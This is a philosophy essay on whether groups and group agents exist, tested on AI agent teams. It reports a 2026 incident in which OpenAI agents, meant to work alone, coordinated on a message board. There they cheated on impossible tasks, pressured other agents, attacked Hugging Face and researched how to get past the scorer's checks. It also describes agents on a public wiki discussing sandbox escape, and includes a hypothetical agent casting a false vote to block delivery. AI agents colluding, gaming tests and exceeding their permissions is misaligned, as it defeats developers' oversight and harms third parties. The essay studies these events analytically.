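Symonds raises a different objection, about sortal terms, here meaning nouns for things we can count, such as "triangle", "tiger" and "team". An easy argument needs sufficient conditions for such a term to apply, and we must be able to understand them without understanding the term. "Triangle" has such conditions, since there is a triangle if there is a plane shape with three angles and three sides. Thomasson claims that every sortal term has conditions like this, but Symonds argues that her reasons support only necessary ones. The story about baubleheads shows that if the word refers to anything, it refers to animals, but it doesn't follow that there are baubleheads whenever there are animals in the lake.

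Symonds also raises a problem about concepts that resembles Brenner's problem about terms. The chain of conditions must go on forever, circle back on itself, or end in thoughts that involve no sortal concepts, and it isn't obvious that we have any such thoughts. Even the thought that it is raining may require the concept of a raindrop.

An argument that some group exists needs only one group term with sufficient conditions, not the claim that all sortal terms have them. "Committee" is a good candidate, because an organisation's rules often specify exactly how to set one up. "Collective" has sufficient conditions in the engineers' reports, because the engineers stipulated them. "Team" is a weaker candidate, because speakers may know that the members of a team have to work together without knowing any list of facts that always guarantees a team.

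Symonds suggests that an ordinary term such as "table" might instead have a rule about evidence: if something looks a certain way and nothing counts against it, there is probably a table. If "team" works like this, the log is good evidence of a team, but other evidence could outweigh it. For instance, the engineers might discover that one program had written all the messages under three names.

Eklund's review of *Ontology Made Easy* suggests that a philosophical argument could outweigh it too. Suppose a philosopher who is usually right tells someone that there are no properties. The listener may still be entitled to believe that a house is red, but perhaps no longer that it has the property of being red. If understanding "team" gives people only an entitlement that can be lost this way, the arguments of Merricks and Sider might defeat it, and the engineers would have to consider those arguments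 after all. To avoid this, Thomasson needs to show that the premises of an easy argument guarantee its conclusion, not just that competent speakers are normally entitled to draw it.

Eklund's objection is more serious for groups than the other two, because it applies even when everyone accepts that the agents exist and agrees on how people use "team". Thomasson has a good answer for committees. If the head of department appointed the committee, the members accepted and nobody has dissolved it, it is hard to see what a philosopher could discover to show that there is no committee. She thinks that a philosopher who says it does not exist in some stricter sense is using a new word spelled like "exist", and has to explain what it means.

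The guarantee is weaker for the invoice agents, because the conditions for "team" are looser. The first engineer can still say that three agents that started an hour ago and will be gone tonight are not a team, though other speakers may disagree and the engineer may have to concede. But even if the engineer is right, it is because a team has to last longer than that, not because the agents failed to make up an object.

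## The parliament: whether group agents exist as easily as groups

Once the climate committee exists, it will presumably start making decisions. Anything that makes decisions seems to be an agent, so perhaps an easy argument can show that group agents exist as well as groups. Popescu (2021) argues that it can in *The Easy Approach to Group Agency*, and her main example is a parliament.

A group agent, as Popescu uses the term, is a group with intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A bus queue has none, and Popescu accepts that Thomasson's arguments for the existence of groups do not show that any group has them. Thomasson leaves open whether any do, though she thinks Gilbert and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have done much to make it plausible that some groups have certain kinds of intentional states.

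### From decisions to agents

Popescu gives three arguments. They share most of their premises, so we can set them out together:

1. The parliament takes decisions for us.
2. Taking a decision is an action.
3. Action implies agency, so whatever acts is an agent.
4. So the parliament is an agent. (This completes the first argument.)
5. The parliament is a group.
6. So the parliament has group agency, and there is such a property. (This completes the second.)
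7. So there are group agents. (This completes the third.)

Anyone who accepts the climate committee will accept that the parliament is a group. It is also hard to deny that taking a decision is an action, and someone who did could start from "The parliament passed a law" instead.

Popescu supports the link between action and agency by comparing two ways a car can be damaged. If a branch falls on the car, nobody calls the branch an agent. If the owner drives into a tree to fake an accident, the owner is the agent of the damage, and the insurance company can sue. She finds the same contrast in politics. A parliament does something when it passes a bad law, but being dissolved by the president is something that happens to it.

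The difficulty is in the first premise. The same reasoning would make a printer an agent, because people say "The printer refuses to print in colour", refusing is an action, and action implies agency. Popescu could fairly reply that people don't mean this about a printer and will take it back if pressed, whereas nobody takes back "The parliament decided to raise the pension age".

But a sentence can be literally true in a sense that doesn't support the argument it appears in. In the legal sense, a parliament takes a decision when enough of its members vote for a motion under its rules, even if they all vote by tossing a coin. In another common sense, to decide is to weigh what you believe against what you want. Popescu needs this second sense, because she defines a group agent as having intentional states. If "takes decisions" means only that motions pass, everyone accepts the first premise,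 but it doesn't follow that the parliament believes or wants anything. If it means that the parliament acts on its own beliefs and desires, the conclusion follows, but the premise is open to dispute.

Popescu gives two replies to the objection that her premises are controversial. The first is that the objection assumes that existing takes more than meeting a term's application conditions, and the second is that competent speakers can tell whether the conditions for collective action hold. The first reply misses the problem about "decide", since someone can accept everything Thomasson says about existence and still doubt that parliaments have beliefs. The second is better, but competent speakers know only that the motion passed. They learn this from the vote count, which could have been the same if the members had voted by tossing coins.

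Popescu's best evidence is that people trust parliaments and hold them responsible for bad laws, and that judges punish corporations. We don't normally blame something unless we think it could have judged better. But she says voters punish a parliament by voting for a different party in the hope of changing who sits there, which is what we would expect if they were blaming the members.

### Ludwig's reading

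The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks that sentences about what groups do are really about what their members do together. As Popescu reports, he starts from "We built a house", which can mean two things:

- On the distributive reading, for each of us there is a building of a house that was that person's own work. If there are two of us, there are two houses.
- On the collective reading, there is one building of a house, and each of us is an agent of it.

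The readings differ over how many events took place. On neither is there a builder in addition to the people.

Ludwig extends this to institutions. On his reading, "The parliament passed the law" reports one event with many agents, who took part as members under rules that give each of them a role. Often most of a group does nothing. In examples from Ludwig (2017), *Proxy Agency*, the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it, and a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. In such cases, what one person or group does counts as the act of another. The same is true of individuals. Someone who has given a lawyer power of attorney can sell a house while asleep, and the sale is genuine even though the seller made no decision at the moment of signing.

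Popescu objects that Ludwig relies on a special standard for what counts as an action. For Ludwig, an action in the primary sense must be directly linked to something the agent does without doing anything else first, such as raising an arm, and groups do nothing of this kind. Popescu takes this to be another of the general tests for existence that Thomasson rejects. She may be right, but the two readings of "We built a house" don't depend on that standard. Those readings are a proposal about what the sentence means, and easy ontologists think that questions about meaning are exactly what philosophers should work on. So Popescu needs to show that Ludwig has the meaning wrong.

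Ludwig's reading shows at most that "The parliament decided" doesn't imply that there are group agents. They could still exist. The coder, for example, might be an agent even though we could describe everything it does as the joint work of a model, a memory and some chips. To find out whether a group is an agent, we need an account of what any agent must be like.

### What List and Pettit require

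*Group Agency* (2011), by List and Pettit, offers such an account. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they first say what agency requires in general and then argue that groups can meet the requirements. There are three, and anything that meets all of them is an agent:

- It has representational states, which stand for how things are. Beliefs are the usual example.
- It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences.
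- It has the capacity to process these states and act on them.

A robot vacuum cleaner comes close to meeting these conditions. It keeps a map of the flat and aims to cover the floor, and when it hits a chair that is not on the map, it updates the map and takes another route. None of the conditions mentions a brain or feelings. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can all meet them. They add that a group's agency depends wholly on how its members behave and how the group organises them, much as a person's agency depends on the parts of the body.

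The account covers machines as well as institutions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List draws a parallel between the two, since both can be goal-directed agents that are not human. This makes it harder for the first engineer to accept the coder as an agent but dismiss the team. If the coder is an agent because it keeps track of the task, pursues it and corrects itself, the engineer can't reject the team just because it isn't a person, and would have to find a condition that the team fails.

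It is not obvious how a team could meet the first condition, which is to have beliefs of its own. The natural suggestion that a team believes whatever most of its members believe can fail even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

### Three votes that do not fit together

Suppose the planner, the coder and the checker vote on whether to deliver the invoice program. They all accept that it is ready if and only if it files both dated and undated invoices correctly.

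| | Does it file dated invoices correctly? | Does it file undated invoices correctly? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder | Yes | No | No |
| Checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because two of the three agents accept each premise and two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from the premises together. This is the discursive dilemma, which Pettit (2003) presents in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* as the general form of a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts. Most of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most that the defendant broke it, while most also find the defendant not liable.

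Under the rule the agents accept, only four sets of answers to the three questions are consistent: yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no. The majority's answers, yes-yes-no, are not among them, so a team that answers all three questions consistently must depart from the majority on at least one, however carefully it counts the votes.

The clash need not be rare. If each of the three agents can give any of the four consistent sets of answers, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A clash occurs only if one agent accepts both premises, another accepts just the first and the third accepts just the second, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. If all combinations were equally likely, the majority's answers would be inconsistent about 9 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model would probably give matching answers more often than under that assumption, so they would clash less.

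One remedy is to vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion. The team then delivers the program, although two of its three members think it isn't ready. Another remedy is to vote only on the conclusion. The team then holds the program back but has no shared view of what is wrong with it, so it can't tell the coder what to fix.

Pettit argues that any group with avowed purposes will face this dilemma and has to resolve it by making its judgements consistent as a group. We can see why if the votes take place on different days. On Monday a majority of the agents votes that the program handles dated invoices, and on Tuesday that it handles undated ones. On Wednesday the shop owner asks for the program, and a majority votes that it isn't ready. If the owner asks which invoices it misfiles, the team's earlier votes imply that there are none. A team that often contradicted itself like this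 would be of little use to the shop owner, or to its own members when they planned the next step.

### What the dilemma shows about a group's beliefs

If the team votes on the premises and delivers the program, "The team judges that the program is ready" can't mean that most of its members judge that it is, because two of the three judge that it isn't. The simplest way of reducing a group's judgements to its members' therefore fails. Ludwig's approach can survive this, because it doesn't have to equate the team's judgement with the majority's view of the conclusion. A defender can say that the three agents together follow a procedure and treat its result as settled.

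The dilemma doesn't show that the team has a mind of its own either. Anyone who knows the six votes on the premises and the rule for combining them can work out the verdict, and no group mind is needed to explain it. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is just a fiction. A realist can answer that someone who knew every number in the coder's model and every message it received could also predict what it would write without mentioning its goals. If that made agency a fiction, single AI agents would be fictions too. This reply seems right, but it only removes an objection, without giving any positive reason to think that the team is an agent.

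A consistent verdict is weak evidence of agency. A short script could collect the votes on the premises and print the conclusion without ever contradicting itself, but nobody would conclude from this that the three voters had formed a group with beliefs. List and Pettit also require a group agent to have aims and the capacity to act on them. The team's verdict does not work like a belief if it has no effect on what the agents do next, or if the team keeps it after the checker has found a new fault.

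A procedure can also give a group a judgement that most of its members believe is wrong. Suppose the coder aims only to stop the delivery. Its tests found nothing wrong with how the program files dated invoices, but it votes that the program misfiles them. The checker votes the same way, which makes a majority, so the team doesn't deliver the program. The team's recorded judgement is now that the program misfiles dated invoices, although the planner and the coder both think it files them correctly. If they are right, the team will waste time on a fault that doesn't exist.

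Some critics of List and Pettit argue that groups open to this kind of manipulation don't behave as we would expect an agent to. That standard may be too strict, since people also end up with false beliefs because of what they want. But it is a reason to check whether the team would notice that a vote conflicts with the test results.

None of this bears on whether there is a fourth thing, since a nihilist about teams can describe the whole episode by referring to the members in the plural. Philosophers don't always separate the question of whether a group exists from the question of whether it is an agent. Spiegel's (2026) *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* is subtitled "Do Groups Really Exist?", but it compares List and Pettit's account of group agency with one based on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved.

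### "The swarm decided"

A parliament might pass a law requiring a balanced budget, and then vote in separate sittings for higher spending and lower taxes. Each vote has a majority, as in the discursive dilemma, but nothing in the parliament's procedure makes anyone compare the three results. A second parliament has the same members with the same opinions, but also a budget committee that checks every bill against the totals and sends back those that conflict. The second parliament is a much better candidate for an agent with a view about public money. A single contradiction doesn't disqualify the first, since people contradict themselves too, but it has no regular way to notice and correct its contradictions.

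"The parliament takes decisions for us" is equally true of both. So we can't tell from the truth of Popescu's premise which of them is an agent in List and Pettit's sense, or whether either is.

It is even harder to tell what a group of AI agents has decided, because a swarm usually has nothing like the constitution that fixes what counts as a parliament's decision. Suppose two hundred agents move their work overnight to a data centre in Oslo, and a newspaper reports that the swarm decided to move. Perhaps each agent compared prices and chose the cheapest offer without any contact with the others. Or perhaps the agents pooled their price reports and voted for Oslo, and those that had favoured Dublin went along with the result. When one of them later reported that the Oslo machines were failing, the others checked the report and they all left.

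The newspaper's sentence fits both stories. In the first, the agents have similar aims but no shared judgements or shared way of correcting them. In the second, they keep a common record of the facts, act on it together and revise it when it turns out to be wrong, which is roughly what List and Pettit require of a group agent.

If newspapers wrote "The swarm decided to move" often enough, it might become ordinary English to say that a swarm decided something whenever many agents did the same thing. By Hirsch's principle of charity, the sentence would then be true in both stories. But it would be true only because "decided" had come to mean less, and nobody could infer from it that the agents had a common aim.

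Thomasson's method still answers part of the question. If a group has beliefs and aims and acts on them, then there is a group agent, and someone who accepts the condition but denies the conclusion has probably misunderstood the words. But the method can't show that a group meets the condition, because knowing how to use "agent" doesn't tell anyone how two hundred programs ended up in Oslo. Investigators could read the logs, or they could intervene, for example by sending one agent a false report that prices in Oslo had doubled. If the agents had chosen Oslo separately, only that one would be likely to leave. If they had chosen it together, the report would reach the others. They might then expose the mistake and keep the first agent there, or they might all leave with it.

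## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI later gave outside investigators the messages and the recorded reasoning of most of the agents involved, so debate about this case can draw on more than news reports of a swarm deciding something. People have still described the same agents as a collective, an organisation and even a civilisation.

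### What the agents did

The fullest independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned.

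OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Flaws in the test made many of the tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July one of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, posted a request for help where others could find it. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

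The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent this successor a file of notes, and the successor began assigning jobs, eventually to hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their jobs to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

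The agents also developed conventions. They used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another, and they set up personal mailboxes. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Some agents also ran tests that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The successor often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily to volunteer. Some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

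On 11 July hundreds of agents left other projects to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. They thought it would check how they had reached their answers, and most of their joint research was about getting past that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

### A "collective", a Board and a set of loops

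Wijk and colleagues put "collective" in quotation marks when they describe agents that took risks for the collective's good, but elsewhere they write of "the agent collective" without quotation marks. Their findings hardly depend on the word, because nearly all of them are about which agents did what, how many and when. Journalists used stronger words. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents built an organisation with a "sprawling hierarchy".

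The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum gives the collective a name. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which is only a place to store messages, from "the Board", a higher-level social entity that the agents formed by using it. He gives four reasons for speaking of such an entity:

- Nobody set it up on purpose.
- Its conventions and projects outlasted individual agents.
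- It was one thing with different roles inside it, such as coordinator and recruiter.
- Agents treated its demands as reasons to act.

Grinbaum thinks this amounts to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The Board had no fixed membership and no single procedure for reaching decisions, so he does not claim that it meets the usual conditions for a group agent. He also does not claim that it was anything metaphysically over and above the agents, and he compares it to queues and markets.

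The computer scientist Cal Newport was much more sceptical. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he explains that an agent is a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. After many rounds the prompt becomes so long that it may confuse the model, so the program can start a second loop with a fresh prompt to handle one step and return the result. Newport concluded that an "agent swarm" was better described as "a prompt management strategy".

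Commenters objected to this account, saying the agents had been working in parallel on separate tasks. On 1 September 2026 Newport added a correction, saying he had looked more closely at the METR report. He wrote that his account fitted the standard swarms in coding tools, but that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops, each of which started few or no loops of its own. OpenAI had also reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation, he added, so the messages between loops might have been "somewhat expected". He left the rest of the post unchanged, including his complaint that people were treating the loops and their model as a single sentient being with malicious intent.

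### The same facts in three languages

Universalists, restrictivists and nihilists can all report what happened. As before, the restrictivist here holds that agents make up a further thing only when messages link them.

| Language | Was there a collective on the board? | Who attacked Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist | There was a sum of the 1,200 agents, as there is of any things | The sum of about 700 of them |
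| Restrictivist | The 1,200 agents made up something, because messages linked them | The thing that about 700 of them made up, because messages linked them too |
| Nihilist | There were 1,200 agents that exchanged messages | About 700 of them, acting together |

A strict nihilist would also replace talk of each agent with talk of particles arranged agent-wise, but that would change nothing about the messages or the attack.

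The universalist's first answer is the least informative of the three, because it would have been the same if every agent had worked alone, as OpenAI intended. To say what was unusual, a universalist has to add that these agents exchanged messages, unlike most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

The table also shows that about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part, although "The collective attacked Hugging Face" sounds as if they all did. It would be just as misleading to say that the 500 refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, so most of the 500 were probably not using the board at the time.

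Thomasson's method gives an easy argument:

1. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on one board, shared out work on common projects and followed conventions that some of them had introduced.
2. If agents do this, there is a collective.
3. There was a collective.

People who trust the METR findings will accept the first premise, at least of the agents taken together, but they may hesitate over the second. Under the invoice engineers' rule, agents form a collective only if they also work on the same job, and the agents on the board had many different tasks. Those with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to fool the scorer, and someone could count finding one as the shared job. An agent that used the board only to ask for help with its own task would then not be part of the collective, but the engineers never had to decide such a case.

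The word "organisation" requires more, because an organisation usually has positions that someone else can take over. PHASEONE10841 had a successor, which comes close to an example. The word "civilisation" requires far more. Newport quotes a Dwarkesh Podcast summary describing "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI, but a few months of messages about cheating on tests do not amount to a civilisation unless the podcast was using the word loosely.

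### Disagreements that disappear

We can restate each of Grinbaum's four points in the plural, mentioning only agents, as a cautious reader of the METR report would. No one planned for the agents to work together. Agents that arrived late followed conventions that earlier ones had begun. Different agents did different jobs. Some agents took requests from the others as reasons to act. A nihilist could accept all of this, and Grinbaum, who claims nothing metaphysically irreducible, has no reason to say that the nihilist has left something out. If he and the nihilist still disagree about whether "the Board" names anything, their dispute is verbal by Hirsch's test, since each can see that what the other says is true in the other's own language.

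Much of the argument over "swarm" is similar. Grinbaum describes how reports summarize a long list of agents' actions as a single action by "the collective". This makes the story easier to follow, and it is harmless as long as readers can recover the list. It does harm if they come to think that something called the Board wanted the attack, or forget to ask what OpenAI's staff should be held responsible for.

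Newport sees no sentient being with malicious intent, which is also consistent with the other accounts. Grinbaum says the question is not whether the Board had a hidden consciousness, and he warns against reading feelings of solidarity into what the agents wrote.

### Disagreements that remain

Newport corrected a factual mistake about who had started the agents and what each was for. He could have done so and still called them loops or a swarm. In a standard swarm, one loop starts the others, gives each a piece of its own job and collects the results. On the board, agents that OpenAI had started separately, with separate tasks, found one another. A nihilist and a universalist would both have to correct the same mistake. A developer would also have to look for the danger in a different place, because a standard swarm has a loop at the top to watch and the board had none.

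People also disagree about whether the cooperation was "emergent". One of Newport's readers said that it was. Another quoted OpenAI's description of the main model as trained "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", and asked what was emergent about a model doing what it was trained to do. Both readers can agree that the cooperation was emergent in the sense that nobody arranged for these agents to cooperate. They disagree about a cause if "emergent" means that the training doesn't explain the cooperation. Comparing models with and without such training in the same situation could help answer that causal question, but Wijk and colleagues could not have tested the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

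"Hierarchy" is partly a factual claim too. About 90 per cent of assignments came from agents other than the successor, which Axios calls the "new boss", and the successor was not one of the attack's main coordinators. If the board had depended on a few leaders, it should have faltered without them. This was nearly tested early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at almost the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The attack then declined sharply, but so many ordinary agents had also stopped that nobody can tell how much the loss of the coordinators contributed.

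Grinbaum's fourth point, that the board's demands changed what agents did, is the most important factual claim in his account, but the evidence for it is mixed. His best example is the agent KAM1196A, which promised to take part in a risky test. It wrote in its reasoning "We should obey collective", but then asked for a delay. After another agent told it to "please honor commit", KAM1196A concluded in its reasoning that it would.

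Grinbaum and Newport both point out that records of reasoning are weak evidence of what causes a model's behaviour, so it is better to look at what the agents did. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a spare copy, but before restoring the file it checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. It went ahead when nobody objected, and the owner later came back and thanked it. The teammate also used the time to test the copy, which may explain part of the delay, but it would have had no reason to announce a countdown without the rule about owners.

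Other agents took the conventions less seriously. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then carried it out. The agent that first proposed a way to send the others information about the scorer prepared its own version, decided the risk to its task was too high, and deleted it minutes before finishing.

Agents who did what others asked may have had their own reasons for doing it. Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, and told one of them that it would lose no score by volunteering. A few agents helped in exchange for help. Obedience may not explain why more than 90 per cent of a group joined an attack within hours, because almost all of these agents ran on the same model and had the same reason to want information about the scorer. Many of them might have joined after reading about the opportunity even if nobody had asked. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents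 expected the attack to be useful and were also inclined to help their peers. To separate these causes, investigators would have to run the same agents with and without a request from the others and compare what they did.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, for much of the reading. They worry that it made the agents look better coordinated than they were. This worry is a reason to be cautious about how common the striking examples are, but less so about the basic figures.

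Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. In one kind of test, this is because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so only other agents can learn from what happens next. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws the general lesson that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. A nihilist can put this in the plural by saying that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. A developer who accepts the lesson in either wording has to test agents together.

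### One swarm or two?

On 4 September 2026 four researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki, reporting about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The researchers call the agents "probably a distinct swarm" from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) likewise calls the July agents "another group", and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the two incidents as separate.

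The researchers looked at posts and dates, and what they found supports their verdict. The verdict would have been pointless if they had been counting mereological sums. A universalist believes in a sum of the wiki agents, a sum of the July agents and a sum of both, whatever the agents did, and a nihilist believes in none of the three.

| | German wiki | July message board |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Timed questions to look up on the web, usually five in a row | Tests of hacking skill |
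| Main period | 24 May to 22 June, with some edits on 1 and 2 July | 8 to 13 July |
| Amount written | About 18,000 posts | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Writers | 3,700 names that agents gave themselves | About 1,200 agents |

The numbers of writers on the July board and the wiki are not directly comparable. Wijk and colleagues could use transcripts to check that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent. The wiki researchers had only the posts, and one agent may have used several names.

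The two groups shared no members, because the agents in the attack started on or after 7 July and the wiki posts date from May and June. The same model may have been running in both places, but that wouldn't make them one group, any more than having members from the same school makes two teams one team.

Shared tasks also suggest two groups. An agent on the wiki could gain directly from another's answer, because other agents later faced the same questions. On the July board, the larger projects were about the scorer, and an answer to a web question would not have helped anyone there.

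Contact between the two swarms is harder to rule out. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another inside the company by 12 May, almost two weeks before the first successful post on the wiki. For about a month, agents were writing in both places. If OpenAI's records showed that some agents had used both and carried information between them, it would be much less natural to speak of two swarms, at least for May and June.

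The many agents that turned up on the same obscure wiki may have found it without any contact. In a discussion of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how they had managed this if they had no other way to communicate. Another replied that each agent had searched separately, and that Kimi K2, another company's model, also tried this wiki early on. The agents' first posts were lists of useful links, and they began to address one another openly only on 16 June. People who agree about every post can still disagree about when the swarm began. They will say May if they think it is enough for agents to use what others have left, and June if they think a swarm requires replies.

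Similar habits are weak evidence of contact too. An agent on the wiki noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name that began with "ZZZ". The July agents began their messages with "zz", which Wijk and colleagues attribute to the agents' usual tool. It listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared at the top. Within the July board, two agents separately came up with the idea of a mailbox about five hours apart. Agents that run on the same model may well find the same solution independently.

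Information can also pass between groups that share no members. OpenAI says it erased the messages on the earlier internal board on 6 July, so the agents that started the next day could not have read them there. But a later set of agents found the July board after 13 July, read its messages and adopted the practice of signing messages. Whether these agents joined the old collective or formed a new one depends on rules for "same collective" that nobody has settled. What they learned from the older messages is a factual question that someone could answer by reading their transcripts.

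Training might pass on a habit even when no messages survive. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If training rewarded agents that did well by using such a board, later versions of the model might look for one without having read any old posts. It is unclear whether the wiki contributed to such a habit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the wiki agents as models in training, but the researchers who found the posts were unsure whether the task was part of training or a test.

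These possibilities require different remedies. If later agents learned the habit from old posts, OpenAI can help prevent a repeat by deleting the posts. If it came from training, deleting them will do little to stop the next agents from building their own board, and OpenAI will have to change how it trains them.

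## Countries that vote on pollution: testing whether a group has goals

The investigators of the July message board could list what the agents did, but they couldn't tell from such a list whether the agents together pursued a goal of their own. Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing claims of this kind by checking whether we can predict what a group does by treating it as a rational agent with a goal. They don't ask whether the group has beliefs and desires in List and Pettit's sense, or whether it feels anything.

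### One agent where there were two

Their simplest case is the actor-critic system. The actor chooses actions using the critic's predictions of reward, and neither aims at the reward itself. The actor is scored on the critic's prediction for the action it chose, regardless of the actual reward, and the critic is scored only on how close its prediction was to that reward.

Researchers often draw diagrams of causes and effects to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Under a standard method of this kind, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, yet the system as a whole seems to have one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggested a simpler diagram in which a single agent picks actions to maximise the reward but, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, did not argue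 that this simplification was legitimate.

Suppose the actor chooses between two actions, A and B, each of which leads to either a good state, which brings a reward 90 per cent of the time, or a bad state, which brings one 10 per cent of the time. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts that the probability of a reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for B, so the actor chooses A. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.34 for A and 0.74 for B, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities.

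The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate. The one-agent model leaves the critic out, so it can't represent what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions. A developer can use it to learn how the system would respond to changes in the world, but needs the detailed model if the worry is a faulty critic.

### What it takes to be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function, U, which gives every possible outcome a number. A policy is a way of choosing actions based on what one observes. Under their main rule for rationality, best response, a policy is rational in a given situation if no other policy would give a higher expected value of U while the rest of the system worked the same way. Something is an agent relative to U if its policy is rational in every possible situation, including ones that never arise.

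The last requirement excludes objects that serve a purpose only by luck. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm would change its prices if its customers began to care more about price. A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

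However, anything passes this test if U gives every outcome the same number. No policy is then better than any other, so even the rock is an agent relative to U. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no informative ones. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock but still counts a device that changes its policy erratically, because a constant utility function permits any behaviour. To exclude the device as well, we have to ask how much the supposed goal helps us predict its behaviour.

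MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed a single agent is. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. They compare two ways of predicting its moves, one that assumes it wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and one that assumes it moves at random, like a coin toss. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the first gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for the second. For this mouse it is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A utility function that the mouse can't affect, such as a constant one, always scores 0.

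### When a simpler model is faithful

For groups, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model, which includes the members, with a simple model that treats the group as one agent. They use two translations. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The other, ω, does the same for interventions, which are changes to how some part of the system works, such as swapping the rewards of the two states. The simple model is a mechanized abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

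τ(what happens in the detailed model after y) = what happens in the simple model after ω(y).

In other words, intervening on the members and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening on the group. If chance plays a part, both orders must give each result the same probability. The models must also match when nobody intervenes.

The actor and the critic together meet this condition even though their aims differ, but agents with exactly the same aim can fail it. Suppose the coder and the checker each choose between an old and a new file format. The job earns 2 points if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old and 0 if they differ, and both agents want as many points as possible. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can stay there while each plays a best response. A single agent that chose for both would always pick the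 new format. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair would count as a collective agent if each expected the other to adapt to its choice. So we can't tell whether agents form a collective agent just by checking whether they want the same thing.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. It concerns strong abstractions, in which every intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one. In such an abstraction, the group is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

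- The members' policies are fixed, so that they would stay the same however the rest of the system worked.
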